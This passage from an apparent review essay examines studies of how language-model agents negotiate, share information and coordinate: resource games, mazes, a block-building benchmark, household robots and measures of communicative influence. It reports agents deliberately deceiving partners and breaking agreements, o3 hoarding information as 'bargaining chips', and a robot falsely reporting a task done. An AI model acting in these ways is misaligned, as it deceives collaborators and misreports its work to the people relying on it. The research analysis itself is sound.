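Equal splits became rarer, presumably because an agent that sees both lists of projects can tell what an equal split would waste. In the wood example, each agent would notice that a third unit of wood doesn't help its partner.

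*Anchoring* is sticking to an early plan when a better one is available. Yao and colleagues count a pair as stubborn when it falls short of the optimum without an overdraw and then buys exactly the same things again. In the main experiment, this happened in 29.2% of the 339 cases where a pair could have improved. After an overdraw, which scores zero, pairs repeated their purchases only 0.6% of the time. Under full transparency, the agents settled on a plan early, and anchoring doubled.

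Agents could also anchor on a partner's opening offer. Proposals of the form "you take this much" usually came in the first message, before either agent had learned anything. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of them, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is forming, committing to and carrying out a joint plan, and that missing information alone does not explain it, but the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks.

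The paper tested full transparency on only one pairing. It says this pairing was chosen as the weakest mixed pair at an M/C of 0.5, with 74.0% efficiency, but its results show only 63.8% for Qwen and Sonnet 4.5. A weaker pair might have gained more from transparency, or less.

It is also unclear whether the transparency was complete. In a variant with only 12 games, Yao and colleagues "additionally exposed" each agent's reward function, and the pairs reached the optimum in 64.6% of rounds, the highest rate they observed. The word "additionally" suggests that agents in the 120 games may have seen what their partner's projects needed but not their partner's rewards. If so, some of the remaining failures could be due to missing information, because an agent can't calculate the joint optimum without those rewards.

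The prompt also told each agent to maximise its own reward, so when their interests conflict, an agent that rejects the joint optimum because its own share is too small is following its instructions. This objection is weak at an M/C of 1.0, where neither agent has to give anything up. The pairs reached the optimum there in 69.4% of rounds with private projects and 64.4% with full transparency. These results are the best evidence for Yao and colleagues' conclusion.

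The last two rows of the table depend on an LLM judge, which Yao and colleagues compared with human annotators on 40 rounds. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often the two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was about 0.4 or more for every label except one, with 0.53 for misaligned mental models and 0.63 for abandoned agreements. The figure for abandoned agreements works out to agreement on 35 of the 40 rounds. People marked eight rounds and the judge marked nine, with six in common.

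With that error rate, the change from 14.8% to 13.8% is not informative. The drop from 37.5% to 1.0% is far too large to be noise, but part of it may be peculiar to this game. The two agents' projects shared the names *project_a* to *project_c* but had different contents. In one transcript that the judge labelled misaligned, each agent cited its own rules for what *project_c* required, as if there were only one such project. Showing both lists clears up this confusion.

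### Forgotten or broken on purpose

The judge found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of all rounds in the main experiment and in 41.7% of overdrawn rounds. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents fail to treat what they said as a limit on what they may buy.

One of their transcripts fits this explanation fairly well. An agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner agreed and bought exactly that. The proposer then recalculated its purchase, saw that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and bought 10. Demand for wood was 12, so both agents scored zero. If they had kept the agreement, they would have earned 18 points in total, one short of the joint optimum. Yao and colleagues say the proposer's scratchpad did not refer to the agreement, but it did mention that the partner would take "around 5-8 stone as discussed", so the agent had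 apparently forgotten only the part about wood.

In another transcript, the agent's behaviour looks more deliberate. It wrote in its scratchpad that its partner had lied in the previous round, then told the partner it was leaning towards one resource but bought mostly another. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its sample reply included the private thought "They might want gold. I should bluff."

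Breaking a promise was often a bad strategy. In the wood example, an agent that promises to take 2 and takes 4 earns nothing unless its partner backs down. But the zero scores don't show that the agent forgot its promise, because it could have remembered and still chosen a bad strategy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that work is still needed to separate communication failures from rational defection. A scripted partner that always kept its word would help, particularly if the prompt also asked for the highest joint reward. Any promises the model still broke would then be harder to explain as distrust or self-interest.

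### Mazes and puzzles

Unlike the agents in Yao and colleagues' game, the two agents in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) have nothing to bargain over, because they are solving a maze together. Each gets a map of a 6×6 grid with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show every cell. The agents must agree on each move, but they may describe it however they like. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the pair stops *b* steps from the goal, the pair scores (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

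Davidson and colleagues ran the oracle baseline in two forms, giving a single agent either the complete map or both half-maps, which it had to merge. Comparing these scores shows how hard it is to combine the information. Comparing the merging agent's score with a pair's score shows how much performance drops when an agent has to work with another.

About a third of the 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier, did significantly worse with two half-maps than with one complete map. Nearly all of them did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, while pairs of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39, although both models could solve the mazes alone.

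Some pairs failed because they never agreed on how to name a square. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one agent wrote coordinates as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same in either order, so comparing those positions did not reveal the mismatch.

The solo agents had an easier procedure, because they could write out a whole route and then review it, while the pairs had to agree on one move at a time. This difference may explain some of the gap. Davidson and colleagues also checked whether pairs were running out of turns or context, and found that this was unlikely to explain the gap.

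*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. The "tax" is the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of two copies that each have half. The solo agent could revise its answer once, to make the comparison fairer.

Every model lost most on spatial puzzles such as mazes, less on questions about relations, such as counting the triangles in a network, and least on constraint puzzles such as seating plans. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success. Sun and colleagues say the loss shrinks steadily as models become more capable, but their chart sorts the models by the size of the loss, which partly explains the smooth trend.

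The tax was negative for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on constraint puzzles, meaning the pairs beat the solo agent. Sun and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the solo agent makes the best possible use of its information. Real models don't, as Wang and colleagues' results with GLM-4.7 also showed.

Sun and colleagues then used an LLM judge to look for four habits in the conversations:

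- The agents make only claims that they can trace to one of their views.
- At least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- The agents write down their combined information before the decisive claim.
- The agent that receives a proposed answer works it out again before accepting it.

At least two of the four were missing in 67% of failed conversations, and all four were present in 12.8%. Instructing agents to follow all four recovered 38.3% of the tax (95% confidence interval about ±14 points).

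In the transcripts, combining the information was the best single predictor of a small tax. But when the instructions were left out one at a time, dropping the one to combine information hardly mattered, since the other three still recovered 36.3%. Without the instruction to work the answer out again, the figure fell to 9.9%. Agents that check an answer properly may have to combine the information anyway, so a separate instruction to do so may add little.

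### Who is in the pair and who speaks first

In Yao and colleagues' game, pairs of different models often did better than pairs of the same model when the players' interests conflicted. At an M/C of 0.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8% efficiency, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet 4.5 and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Yao and colleagues suggest that diverse behaviour helps.

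Pairing different models seems to have helped only by reducing how often the pair overdrew, perhaps because copies of the same model tend to press a claim or give way at the same moment. The mixed pair overdrew in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for two Sonnets and 22.7% for two GPT-5 minis. It was no better at finding good deals. In rounds without overdrawing, all three pairs averaged between 88% and 91% efficiency. The mixed pair also reached the joint optimum slightly less often than two GPT-5 minis did. A weak partner mattered more when interests were fully compatible. GPT-5 mini reached 94.0% with a copy of itself and 87.4% with Qwen.

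Mixed pairs had less of an advantage in the mazes, where agents need a common way to describe the grid. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini scored higher with copies of themselves (0.36 and 0.39, respectively) than with each other (0.32 or 0.28, depending on which spoke first). Davidson and colleagues also found that copies were less likely to disagree. Shared habits help when agents must adopt the same convention but can hurt when they must make different claims on a limited supply.

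The order of speaking also mattered in the mazes. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3's usual opening message listed every cell on its map with coordinates and asked about the hidden ones. When GPT-4.1-mini opened by proposing a single step, o3 tended to follow and plan one step at a time. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini replaced it. This still raised the score substantially. Bringing o3 in after two weak agents had already talked for several turns helped less.

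Sun and colleagues' mixed pairs did not show the same benefit. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.706 when GPT-5 was the first agent and 0.756 when it was the second. The order made almost no difference for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-nano (0.731 and 0.732). Letting the stronger model open the conversation is therefore reasonable for mazes but not established as a general rule.

### Unable or unwilling to help

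A team can underperform because agents ignore requests or because they never make them. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, used scripted partners to distinguish these two causes. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information, and each always has two tasks that need four pieces apiece. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can request and send as much as they like, and the sender keeps its copy. Every agent is prompted to maximise total revenue. An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so it neither gains nor loses any by sending information.

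The best policy is to request everything missing, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that did this finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues also tested the models with half of the exchange automated. In one condition, a script made all the requests and the models decided whether to answer them. In the other, a script answered all the requests, but the models had to make them and submit their tasks. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of the program's score, averaged over five runs.

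| Model | No script | Script answers requests | Script makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both started with low scores, but for opposite reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash did well once a script made the requests, so it answered requests but was poor at making them. o3 did well only when a script answered the requests, which suggests that it could do the work but did not share what it had.

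Other evidence supports this reading of o3. A search for phrases about withholding or leverage found them in 39.3% of o3's private reasoning entries and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100.

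The case against o3-mini is much weaker. It answered 94.6% of requests when there was no script, and only 0.1% of its private reasoning contained such phrases. Its score should have risen if the script's perfect requests only removed a source of error, but it fell by two thirds. The script asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and the volume of requests may have overwhelmed the agents. The share of completed tasks that o3-mini submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7%, which is a failure of competence in a condition meant to isolate cooperation. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless count o3-mini among the models that mainly fail to cooperate.

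GPT-5-mini is hard to classify for a different reason. The scripted runs suggest that it fails to share, but a short explanation of the best policy doubled its output, while the bonus for sharing raised it by 75%.

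## Scoring messages separately from the finished task

A control condition can show that a team communicates badly, but not which messages are at fault. Some researchers therefore grade the messages as well as the result. This is difficult because the messages can each be accurate, new and clear, but together still not tell anyone what to do.

For example, a structure of coloured blocks might have a large orange block at one corner. An agent facing the left wall sees only the end of this block and correctly reports that the corner needs something orange. An agent facing the far wall sees the block's full length, but its message describes a different block, and it sees only one end of that one. Both messages are true and useful, but a builder who reads them still can't tell what size either block should be.

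### Three walls and one Builder

Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *CRAFT*, turned this problem into a construction game. The target stands on a 3×3 grid, in stacks of up to three blocks. A small block fills one cell, and a large block fills two neighbouring cells on the same layer. Three agents, the Directors, each see one wall of the target (left, far or right). A fourth agent, the Builder, sees the board but not the target. The board starts empty, and each of the 20 turns has three steps:

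1. One to three Directors, chosen at random, reason privately and then send a public message.
2. The Builder reads that turn's messages and a list of up to five moves that software has checked against the target.
3. The Builder places a block, removes a block or asks a question. The software rejects any move that is physically impossible.

The list is meant to keep the Builder's own skill out of the test. The Builder only has to recognise which listed move a Director is describing, and should ask a question if none fits.

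Fifteen models each directed 20 games, with copies of one model as all three Directors. GPT-4o-mini was always the Builder.

The three walls cover 21 of each target's 21 to 25 filled cells, and any others are in two inner stacks. The paper says several times that the Director facing the far wall can see these stacks. But it defines that Director's view as the far row alone, and the Builder's prompt lists both stacks as invisible to every Director. On that definition, at least 13 of the 20 targets contain blocks that no Director could describe.

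### A model of the speaker and three grades

Nath and colleagues start from the *bounded pragmatic speaker*, a model of language use that Khanh Nguyen published in 2024. Leaving out the context, which affects every term, its formula is

P(*u*) ∝ S(*u* | *z*) × L(*z* | *u*).

Here *z* is what the speaker wants to convey and *u* is a possible message. S is the probability that the speaker comes up with that message, and L is the probability that a listener would recover *z* from it. The sign ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1.

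Suppose a Director wants a large orange block across two cells. It might say "orange, bottom left", with S = 0.6 and L = 0.3, or give the full description, with S = 0.4 and L = 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.36, so the model predicts the full description two thirds of the time, although the short one comes to mind more easily. (These numbers are invented.)

For three Directors, the formula multiplies three speaker terms by one term for a listener who has heard everything:

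P(*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃) ∝ S₁ × S₂ × S₃ × L(*z* | *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃).

A set of messages is good if the Directors could plausibly produce it and the Builder can use the messages together to work out what is missing.

The paper's definition of L undermines this idea. It sets L proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of three rewards, one for the progress due to each Director's message. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, L splits into three factors, as the paper's appendix shows. A message then has the same value whatever the other Directors say, even if two Directors give the same instruction. To represent a joint listener, the reward would have to depend on all three messages at once.

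The grades do not share this flaw. A language model, again GPT-4o-mini, answers a list of questions with yes (1), no (0) or unclear (0.5), and the answers are averaged:

- *Spatial grounding* covers a Director's private reasoning. The seven questions include whether it identifies a missing block, gets the layer and size right, and proposes something physically possible.
- *Mind modelling* covers a single public message. The eight questions include whether it adds anything new, uses what only this Director can see, and deals with conflicting instructions.
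- *Pragmatic sufficiency* covers all of a turn's messages together. The main question is whether a sensible Builder could pick a correct move from these messages alone.

### Better grades, less progress

The table shows some of the results from March 2026. Progress is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the final board matches the target.

| Directors | Spatial grounding | Mind modelling | Sufficiency | Progress |
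|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.356 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.509 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.492 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.142 | 0.334 | 0.617 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.481 | 0.312 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.444 | 0.285 |
| Average, 7 proprietary models | 0.829 | 0.642 | 0.452 | 0.387 |
| Average, 8 open-weight models | 0.658 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.525 |

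The paper defines progress as the mean of three measures, but for 14 of the 15 models, the mean of the published measures is 3 to 5 points higher than the published progress score. The discrepancy hardly affects the ranking.

Nath and colleagues call the proprietary models "frontier", although the group includes small and older models such as GPT-4o-mini. On average, the proprietary models reasoned better about their walls and wrote better messages than the open-weight models, but their teams built less. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, made more than twice as much progress as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress but had the lowest mind-modelling grade.

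The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks from the averages. Progress among the proprietary models ranged from 0.257 to 0.675, and if each model counts as one observation, the gap in progress is only about 1.9 standard errors. DeepSeek-V2-Lite alone accounts for much of the gap in grounding. Without it, the open-weight average would be 0.73. The settings also differed, since the open-weight models always gave their most probable reply, up to 512 tokens, while the proprietary models' replies were partly random and could run to 2,000 or 3,000 tokens.

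Looking at all 15 models together is safer. Their mind-modelling grades and progress had a correlation of −0.60, so a high grade for messages was not a sign of a good team.

Sufficiency seems to do better within games, where it was much lower on turns when the Builder did not make a listed move. The other two grades barely differed between those turns and the rest. But the judge read the Builder's explanation of its move, so it had some information about the outcome when it graded the messages. One of its six questions also applied only to turns when the Builder had gone wrong.

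Across models, the overall sufficiency grade was almost unrelated to progress (the published averages give a correlation of about −0.14). One question within that grade, whether a sensible Builder could choose correctly from the messages alone, had a correlation of +0.67 with progress. That question is the closest to what sufficiency is supposed to mean, and averaging it with the others hid this relationship.

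### Were removals to blame?

Nath and colleagues attribute the poor building to excessive removals. They took the share of turns in which the Builder tried to remove a block and subtracted the share in which the pre-checked list called for a removal. The excess was 47 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2 for Gemini-3-Flash. Mistral-7B's Builder tried to remove blocks less often than the list called for. Across the 15 models, the correlation between this excess and progress was −0.78.

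In their account, a Director that concentrates on its own wall notices errors that the others can't see and asks for corrections. Several Directors may ask for different corrections, and the team spends its turns undoing work. In one game with Qwen-2.5-32B, a Director kept asking the Builder to remove a large orange block from the bottom layer, but the block was one layer up. The Builder tried to remove the bottom block on three of five turns, and each time the software rejected the move because another block was on top.

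The statistical case is a *mediation analysis*, which tests whether one factor affects a result through another. Here it tests whether how far messages focus on what only their sender can see affects progress through excess removals. Message focus alone accounts for 33% of the variation in progress, excess removals alone for 61%, and the two together for 63%. With removals held constant, the correlation between message focus and progress shrinks to −0.25 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.37). Nath and colleagues conclude that removals fully explain the link.

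Fifteen models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining correlation, calculated by the standard method, runs from about −0.69 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with either no direct effect or a strong one.

A separate analysis of the proprietary models gives a correlation of −0.97 between removals and progress. The reported p-value matches a sample of five models, but the paper says there were seven. Recalculating from the published figures for all seven gives about −0.93, so the association holds in this sample. The paper also describes the problem as specific to frontier models, but its main example comes from the open-weight Qwen-2.5-32B, which had an excess of 37 points.

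Removals could also be a symptom of failure, because a team that keeps misplacing blocks has more to remove and makes less progress. Nath and colleagues reply that weak teams removed too much early, before errors had piled up, but a Builder can misplace a block on the first turn.

The rules for making the list add to the doubt. On a literal reading, the list includes a removal only when a stack has reached or passed its target height. Suppose a stack should have three small blocks and so far has one, of the wrong colour. Replacing it immediately and finishing the stack takes four moves. Following the list would instead mean placing the second and third blocks on top of the wrong one. Removing all three and rebuilding the stack would then bring the total to eight moves. A Director that asked for the removal immediately would be giving good advice, but the analysis would count it as excessive.

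The turn limit leaves little room for corrections. A target with 23 filled cells and six large blocks takes 17 moves, which leaves three spare turns. Removing a correct block uses two turns, one to remove it and one to put it back, so two such mistakes make it impossible to finish. Only 16 of the 300 games ended with a complete structure before the last turn. Running the same games with 40 turns, or with removals forbidden, would test the explanation much better than another correlation would.

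### What the Builder could do without messages

A more basic problem is that a Builder could use the pre-checked list to build the structure without reading any messages. Starting from an empty board, every listed move places a correct block. A program that ignored the Directors and took any listed move would fill at least 20 cells correctly in 20 turns, which is at least 80% of even the largest target. The best team, with Gemini-3-Flash as Directors, got 71.6% of blocks right, and the team with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 33.2%.

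The paper reports no such no-talk baseline, and including one might change how we interpret the main result. All 15 teams did worse than this simple program would have, so the Directors' messages seem to have lowered the score by drawing the Builder away from the list.

The Builder often made moves that were not on the list. When correct moves were available, it made one 82% of the time with Gemini-3-Flash and 45% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With every model, it asked at most one question in about 400 turns. Its prompt may have encouraged this behaviour by instructing it to follow two Directors who agreed and otherwise to choose the most specific instruction. Under that rule, a detailed but mistaken message would do more harm than a vague one.

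This could explain how Gemini-3-Flash did so well with such low grades. In a separate analysis of which Director the Builder had followed, Nath and colleagues discarded 21% of Gemini-3-Flash's cases, the highest share for any proprietary model, because the messages were empty, cut off, copied or otherwise unusable. A Builder that receives an empty message still has up to five correct moves available. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the results at least as well as the one about removals.

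The most common error for nearly every model was a move on the wrong layer, which also suggests that the Builder was at fault. The Builder could see how high each stack was, and its prompt included instructions to work out the layer from the board and never trust the Directors' layers. The orange block move was another such error. The Directors named the wrong layer, but a careful Builder could have corrected them.

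### A language model as the grader

Nath and colleagues say there were too many logs for humans to grade. Instead, they compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with GPT-4o's on a sample of about 1,500 cases. The two models gave the same answer to 60% of the grounding questions, 68% of the mind-modelling questions and 83% of the sufficiency questions. The weighted kappas, which treat "unclear" as a partial match, were 0.28, 0.40 and 0.50 respectively.

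Agreement between the two judges varied widely by question. They agreed 36% of the time on whether a message reflected what the Builder already knew (kappa 0.04, hardly better than chance) and 72% of the time on the question behind the removal explanation (kappa 0.46). GPT-4o was the stricter judge overall, but both ranked the 15 models similarly on most questions.

Similar rankings give some support to comparisons between models, but they can't show that either judge is right, because two models from one developer may miss the same errors. As a Director, GPT-4o-mini reached a progress score of only 0.333, so it was grading other models' reasoning on a task it did poorly itself. The grounding judge could check messages against the target view and the correct moves, which makes grading easier than playing. The mind-modelling judge did not have the correct moves, so it could reward a specific,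 original and confident message that described the wrong block.

A few hundred turns, graded by people who couldn't see the outcome, would be enough to show whether the judge mistakes fluent messages for useful ones. Yao and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators in the resource-allocation game, but on only 40 rounds.

### Shared maps or divided work

Software can replace some of this judgement if it keeps track of what each agent knows. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür did this in their household-robot study (May 2026), which added a message channel to PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks. A typical instruction is to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Of the two robots, one has four legs and the other is humanoid. Only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on.

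The software keeps two sets for each robot. One contains the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. The other, its belief set, also contains everything its partner has mentioned. The overlap between the robots' sets is the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

overlap = |*X*₀ ∩ *X*₁| / |*X*₀ ∪ *X*₁|.

The *alignment gap* is the overlap of the robots' belief sets minus the overlap of what they have seen. It is meant to isolate the overlap that comes from talking.

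Suppose the first robot has seen a kettle and a table, and the second has seen the table and a lamp. They share one item out of three, so the overlap is 1/3. If the first robot mentions the kettle, the second adds it to its beliefs. They now share two items out of three, so the alignment gap is +1/3. If the first robot then mentions a backpack that neither has seen, the second adds that too. The overlap falls to 2/4 and the gap to +1/6.

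Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared five conditions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth column below leaves out mentions of items that neither robot had seen.

| Condition | Overlap of things seen | Overlap of beliefs | Overlap of beliefs, unseen items left out | Messages per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 71% |
| Messages use a turn | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 53% |
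| Messages use a turn, encouraged | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Messages free | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 13.4 | 41% |
| Messages free, encouraged | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 19.2 | 39% |

(One row contains an error. With free, encouraged messages, the published gap is −0.07, but the two overlaps differ by −0.12.)

By the end of an episode, the silent robots had seen nearly all the same things, but the talking robots had not. The talking robots' beliefs also overlapped less than the silent robots' in every condition, even with the unseen items left out. Seeing different things would be sensible if the talking robots had split up the search and told each other what they found, but their beliefs should then have overlapped at least as much as the silent robots' did. When messages used a turn, the gap in belief overlap started out positive and fell below zero as more unseen items came up.

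Talking therefore helped the robots divide the work but didn't give them a shared understanding of the situation. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür summarized this on a later conference poster as "Coordination is not alignment". Robots that talked almost stopped choosing the same action on the same object. But duplicated work may have helped the silent teams, because a robot that follows its partner around will finish what the partner leaves undone. In several episodes with talking, one robot reported that a stage was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped too early. In the same episodes without talking, the robots kept going and finished the remaining steps.

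The way items enter the sets largely determines the sign of the alignment gap, so the sign is weaker evidence than it appears. If a robot mentions something it has seen, its partner's beliefs can only move closer to its own. The gap therefore could not have been negative once Dongre and Hakkani-Tür excluded unseen items, and they report that it was positive in every condition. Mentioning an item the speaker hasn't seen lowers the overlap, because the software adds the item only to the listener's beliefs. If the listener then repeats the item, it enters the first speaker's beliefs too and counts as agreement, even if both robots are wrong.

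The classification of unseen items may also be unreliable. In one successful episode, the four-legged robot reported that it had put the pineapple on a particular kitchen counter and asked its partner to put the toy food beside it. If the report was true, the robot had seen the pineapple, the counter and the kitchen, so at most one item was unseen, but the software counted two. On 60 other messages, a GPT-4.1-mini judge caught many references that the software missed and classed 82% of references as unseen by either robot, compared with 67% for the software. No human check of either method is reported.

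Another measure shows whether robots choose to mention things that are new to their partner. It is the share of mentioned items that are new to the partner, minus the same share for all items the sender has seen. When messages used a turn, the score was −0.09, so the robots slightly favoured things both had already seen. Most of this came from plans, which scored −0.16. That isn't necessarily a fault, since two robots deciding who will carry a lamp have to mention the lamp. Status reports scored about zero, but fell to −0.19 when messages did not use a turn, because the robots kept sending almost identical updates.

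Unsurprisingly, free messages did not help. According to the paper, each episode allowed 10,000 steps and each message took a robot one step, so four messages used almost none of them. (The poster gives a limit of 2,000 steps, but the pineapple episode ran for 6,869.) The more serious drawback was that a robot could not choose a physical action while sending a message.

Dialogue was useful in the pineapple episode, where the steps had to be done in order. One robot placed the first object and sent the other an exact instruction for the second. The team completed the whole task, while the silent robots completed a third of it.

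In the episode with the false report, the robots had to move a kettle to the entryway. The first robot announced at the start that it had done so. The second correctly reported that it couldn't find the kettle, but then confirmed the move anyway. When the first robot admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the second wrongly told it that this stage was already complete. The talking team completed none of the task, although silent robots had completed 83% of it. The alignment measure cannot detect an error like this, because its sets record which objects a robot knows about but not where it believes they are.

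## Testing whether persuasion changes beliefs and actions

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's software added an object to a robot's beliefs whenever its partner mentioned it, even if the robot ignored the message. To find out whether a message affects its listener, an evaluator has to change the message and see whether the listener acts differently.

### Sending a signal and using one

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or will do. *Positive listening* means that another agent changes its beliefs or behaviour in response. For example, A is signalling if it says "left" only when the left door is safe, and B is listening if it would push left after "left" and right after "right". A single message that changes B's behaviour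 is enough to meet the definition of listening, which *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls "a relatively weak demand".

Agents can learn to signal even when no other agent responds. Lowe and colleagues found this by training small neural networks, not language models, to play a simple game. In each round, two agents saw a new table of random payoffs, exchanged one-symbol messages and then chose their actions simultaneously. After training, an agent's message helped to predict its own next action. Lowe and colleagues measured this with *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when they are unrelated.

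They then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The messages could no longer help anyone, yet speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Size of payoff table | Normal messages | Scrambled messages | Separate networks for messages and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.028 |
| 4×4 | 0.510 | 0.487 | 0.124 |
| 8×8 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 0.020 |

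The agents also earned about as much with scrambled messages as with normal ones. The signals were a by-product of using one network to choose both messages and actions, and they mostly disappeared when Lowe and colleagues used separate networks. The messages were of little use to the listeners, because the payoff table let them predict the other agent's action about as well without the message.

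Language-model agents also use the same network to write messages and choose actions. An agent that has chosen the left door may well mention it whether or not its partner is paying attention. So a transcript in which an agent's messages match its actions is not evidence that the messages influenced any other agent.

### Measuring influence

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*. The evaluator replaces the sender's message and keeps everything else the same. With a language model, this could mean copying B's prompt up to the point where the message arrives, running it many times with "left" and many times with "right", and recording B's choices. The influence is the mutual information between the imposed message *m* and the next action *a*:

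I(M; A) = Σₘ Σₐ *p*(*m*) *p*(*a* | *m*) log₂ [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)].

Suppose the doors are light enough for B to open one alone. The evaluator imposes "left" and "right" equally often, and B picks the named door 90% of the time. Each door is then chosen half the time overall, so

I = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The influence would reach its maximum of 1 bit if B always followed the messages. If the messages are always right about which door is safe, B succeeds 90% of the time. If they are right only half the time, B responds to each message in the same way, so the influence is still 0.53 bits, but success falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. If they are always wrong, success falls to 10%. Causal influence therefore measures how strongly B responds to a message, not whether following it helps B succeed.

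The influence also has to be calculated separately for each situation. Suppose B perfectly follows private instructions to copy A's door in half the rounds and choose the other door in the rest. Averaged over all rounds, B pushes left half the time whatever A says, so the messages seem to have no influence. But under either instruction, B's choice depends entirely on the message, and the influence is 1 bit.

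*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, describes high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening. "Necessary" isn't quite right under Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, which weights each message by how likely the sender was to send it in that situation. If an honest A sees a safe left door, it always says "left", so the mutual information is zero even if B always does what A says. Imposing both messages equally often avoids this problem.

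In Lowe and colleagues' game, changing the message made almost no difference to the next action. Influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of games with 2×2 payoffs and 99.9% of games with 8×8 payoffs. Their published scores have a minimum well above zero, so they can't be compared with the bits in the door example. The test covers only the next action, so it would miss a message that leads an agent to gather wood now for a teammate to use much later.

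### Four outcomes an evaluator can measure

Studies of language-model persuasion usually measure one or more of four outcomes. None of them can stand in for the other three.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | The agent says it agrees. | The agent may be going along with the conversation, and may not act on what it says. |
| Probed belief | The agent's answers to a private question shift, perhaps gradually. | The shift may depend on the wording of the question, and may not affect the agent's work. |
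| Choice | The agent acts differently when only the message changes. | The new choice may be worse, and the agent may have made it without changing its mind. |
| Joint result | The team does better or worse. | The improvement may come from luck or from something other than the message. |

A judge's grade for message quality, as in CRAFT, is not on the list because it describes the message and not the listener.

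### Changes of opinion that agents do not announce

In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Salesforce compared what agents wrote with a private probe of their beliefs. They placed 18 to 42 agents in a social network copied from the links between real Twitter users. In each simulation, either one agent argued for a policy statement or two agents argued opposite sides of it. For ten rounds, the other agents, called listeners, read a feed and could take actions such as posting, commenting, reposting and liking. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations with 55 statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro).

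After each round, they asked every listener how far it agreed with the statement, with seven possible answers. Instead of recording one answer, they used the probability *p*ₖ that the model gave to each answer *k*, and calculated a belief score from 0 to 1:

*b* = Σₖ *p*ₖ (*k* − 1)/6.

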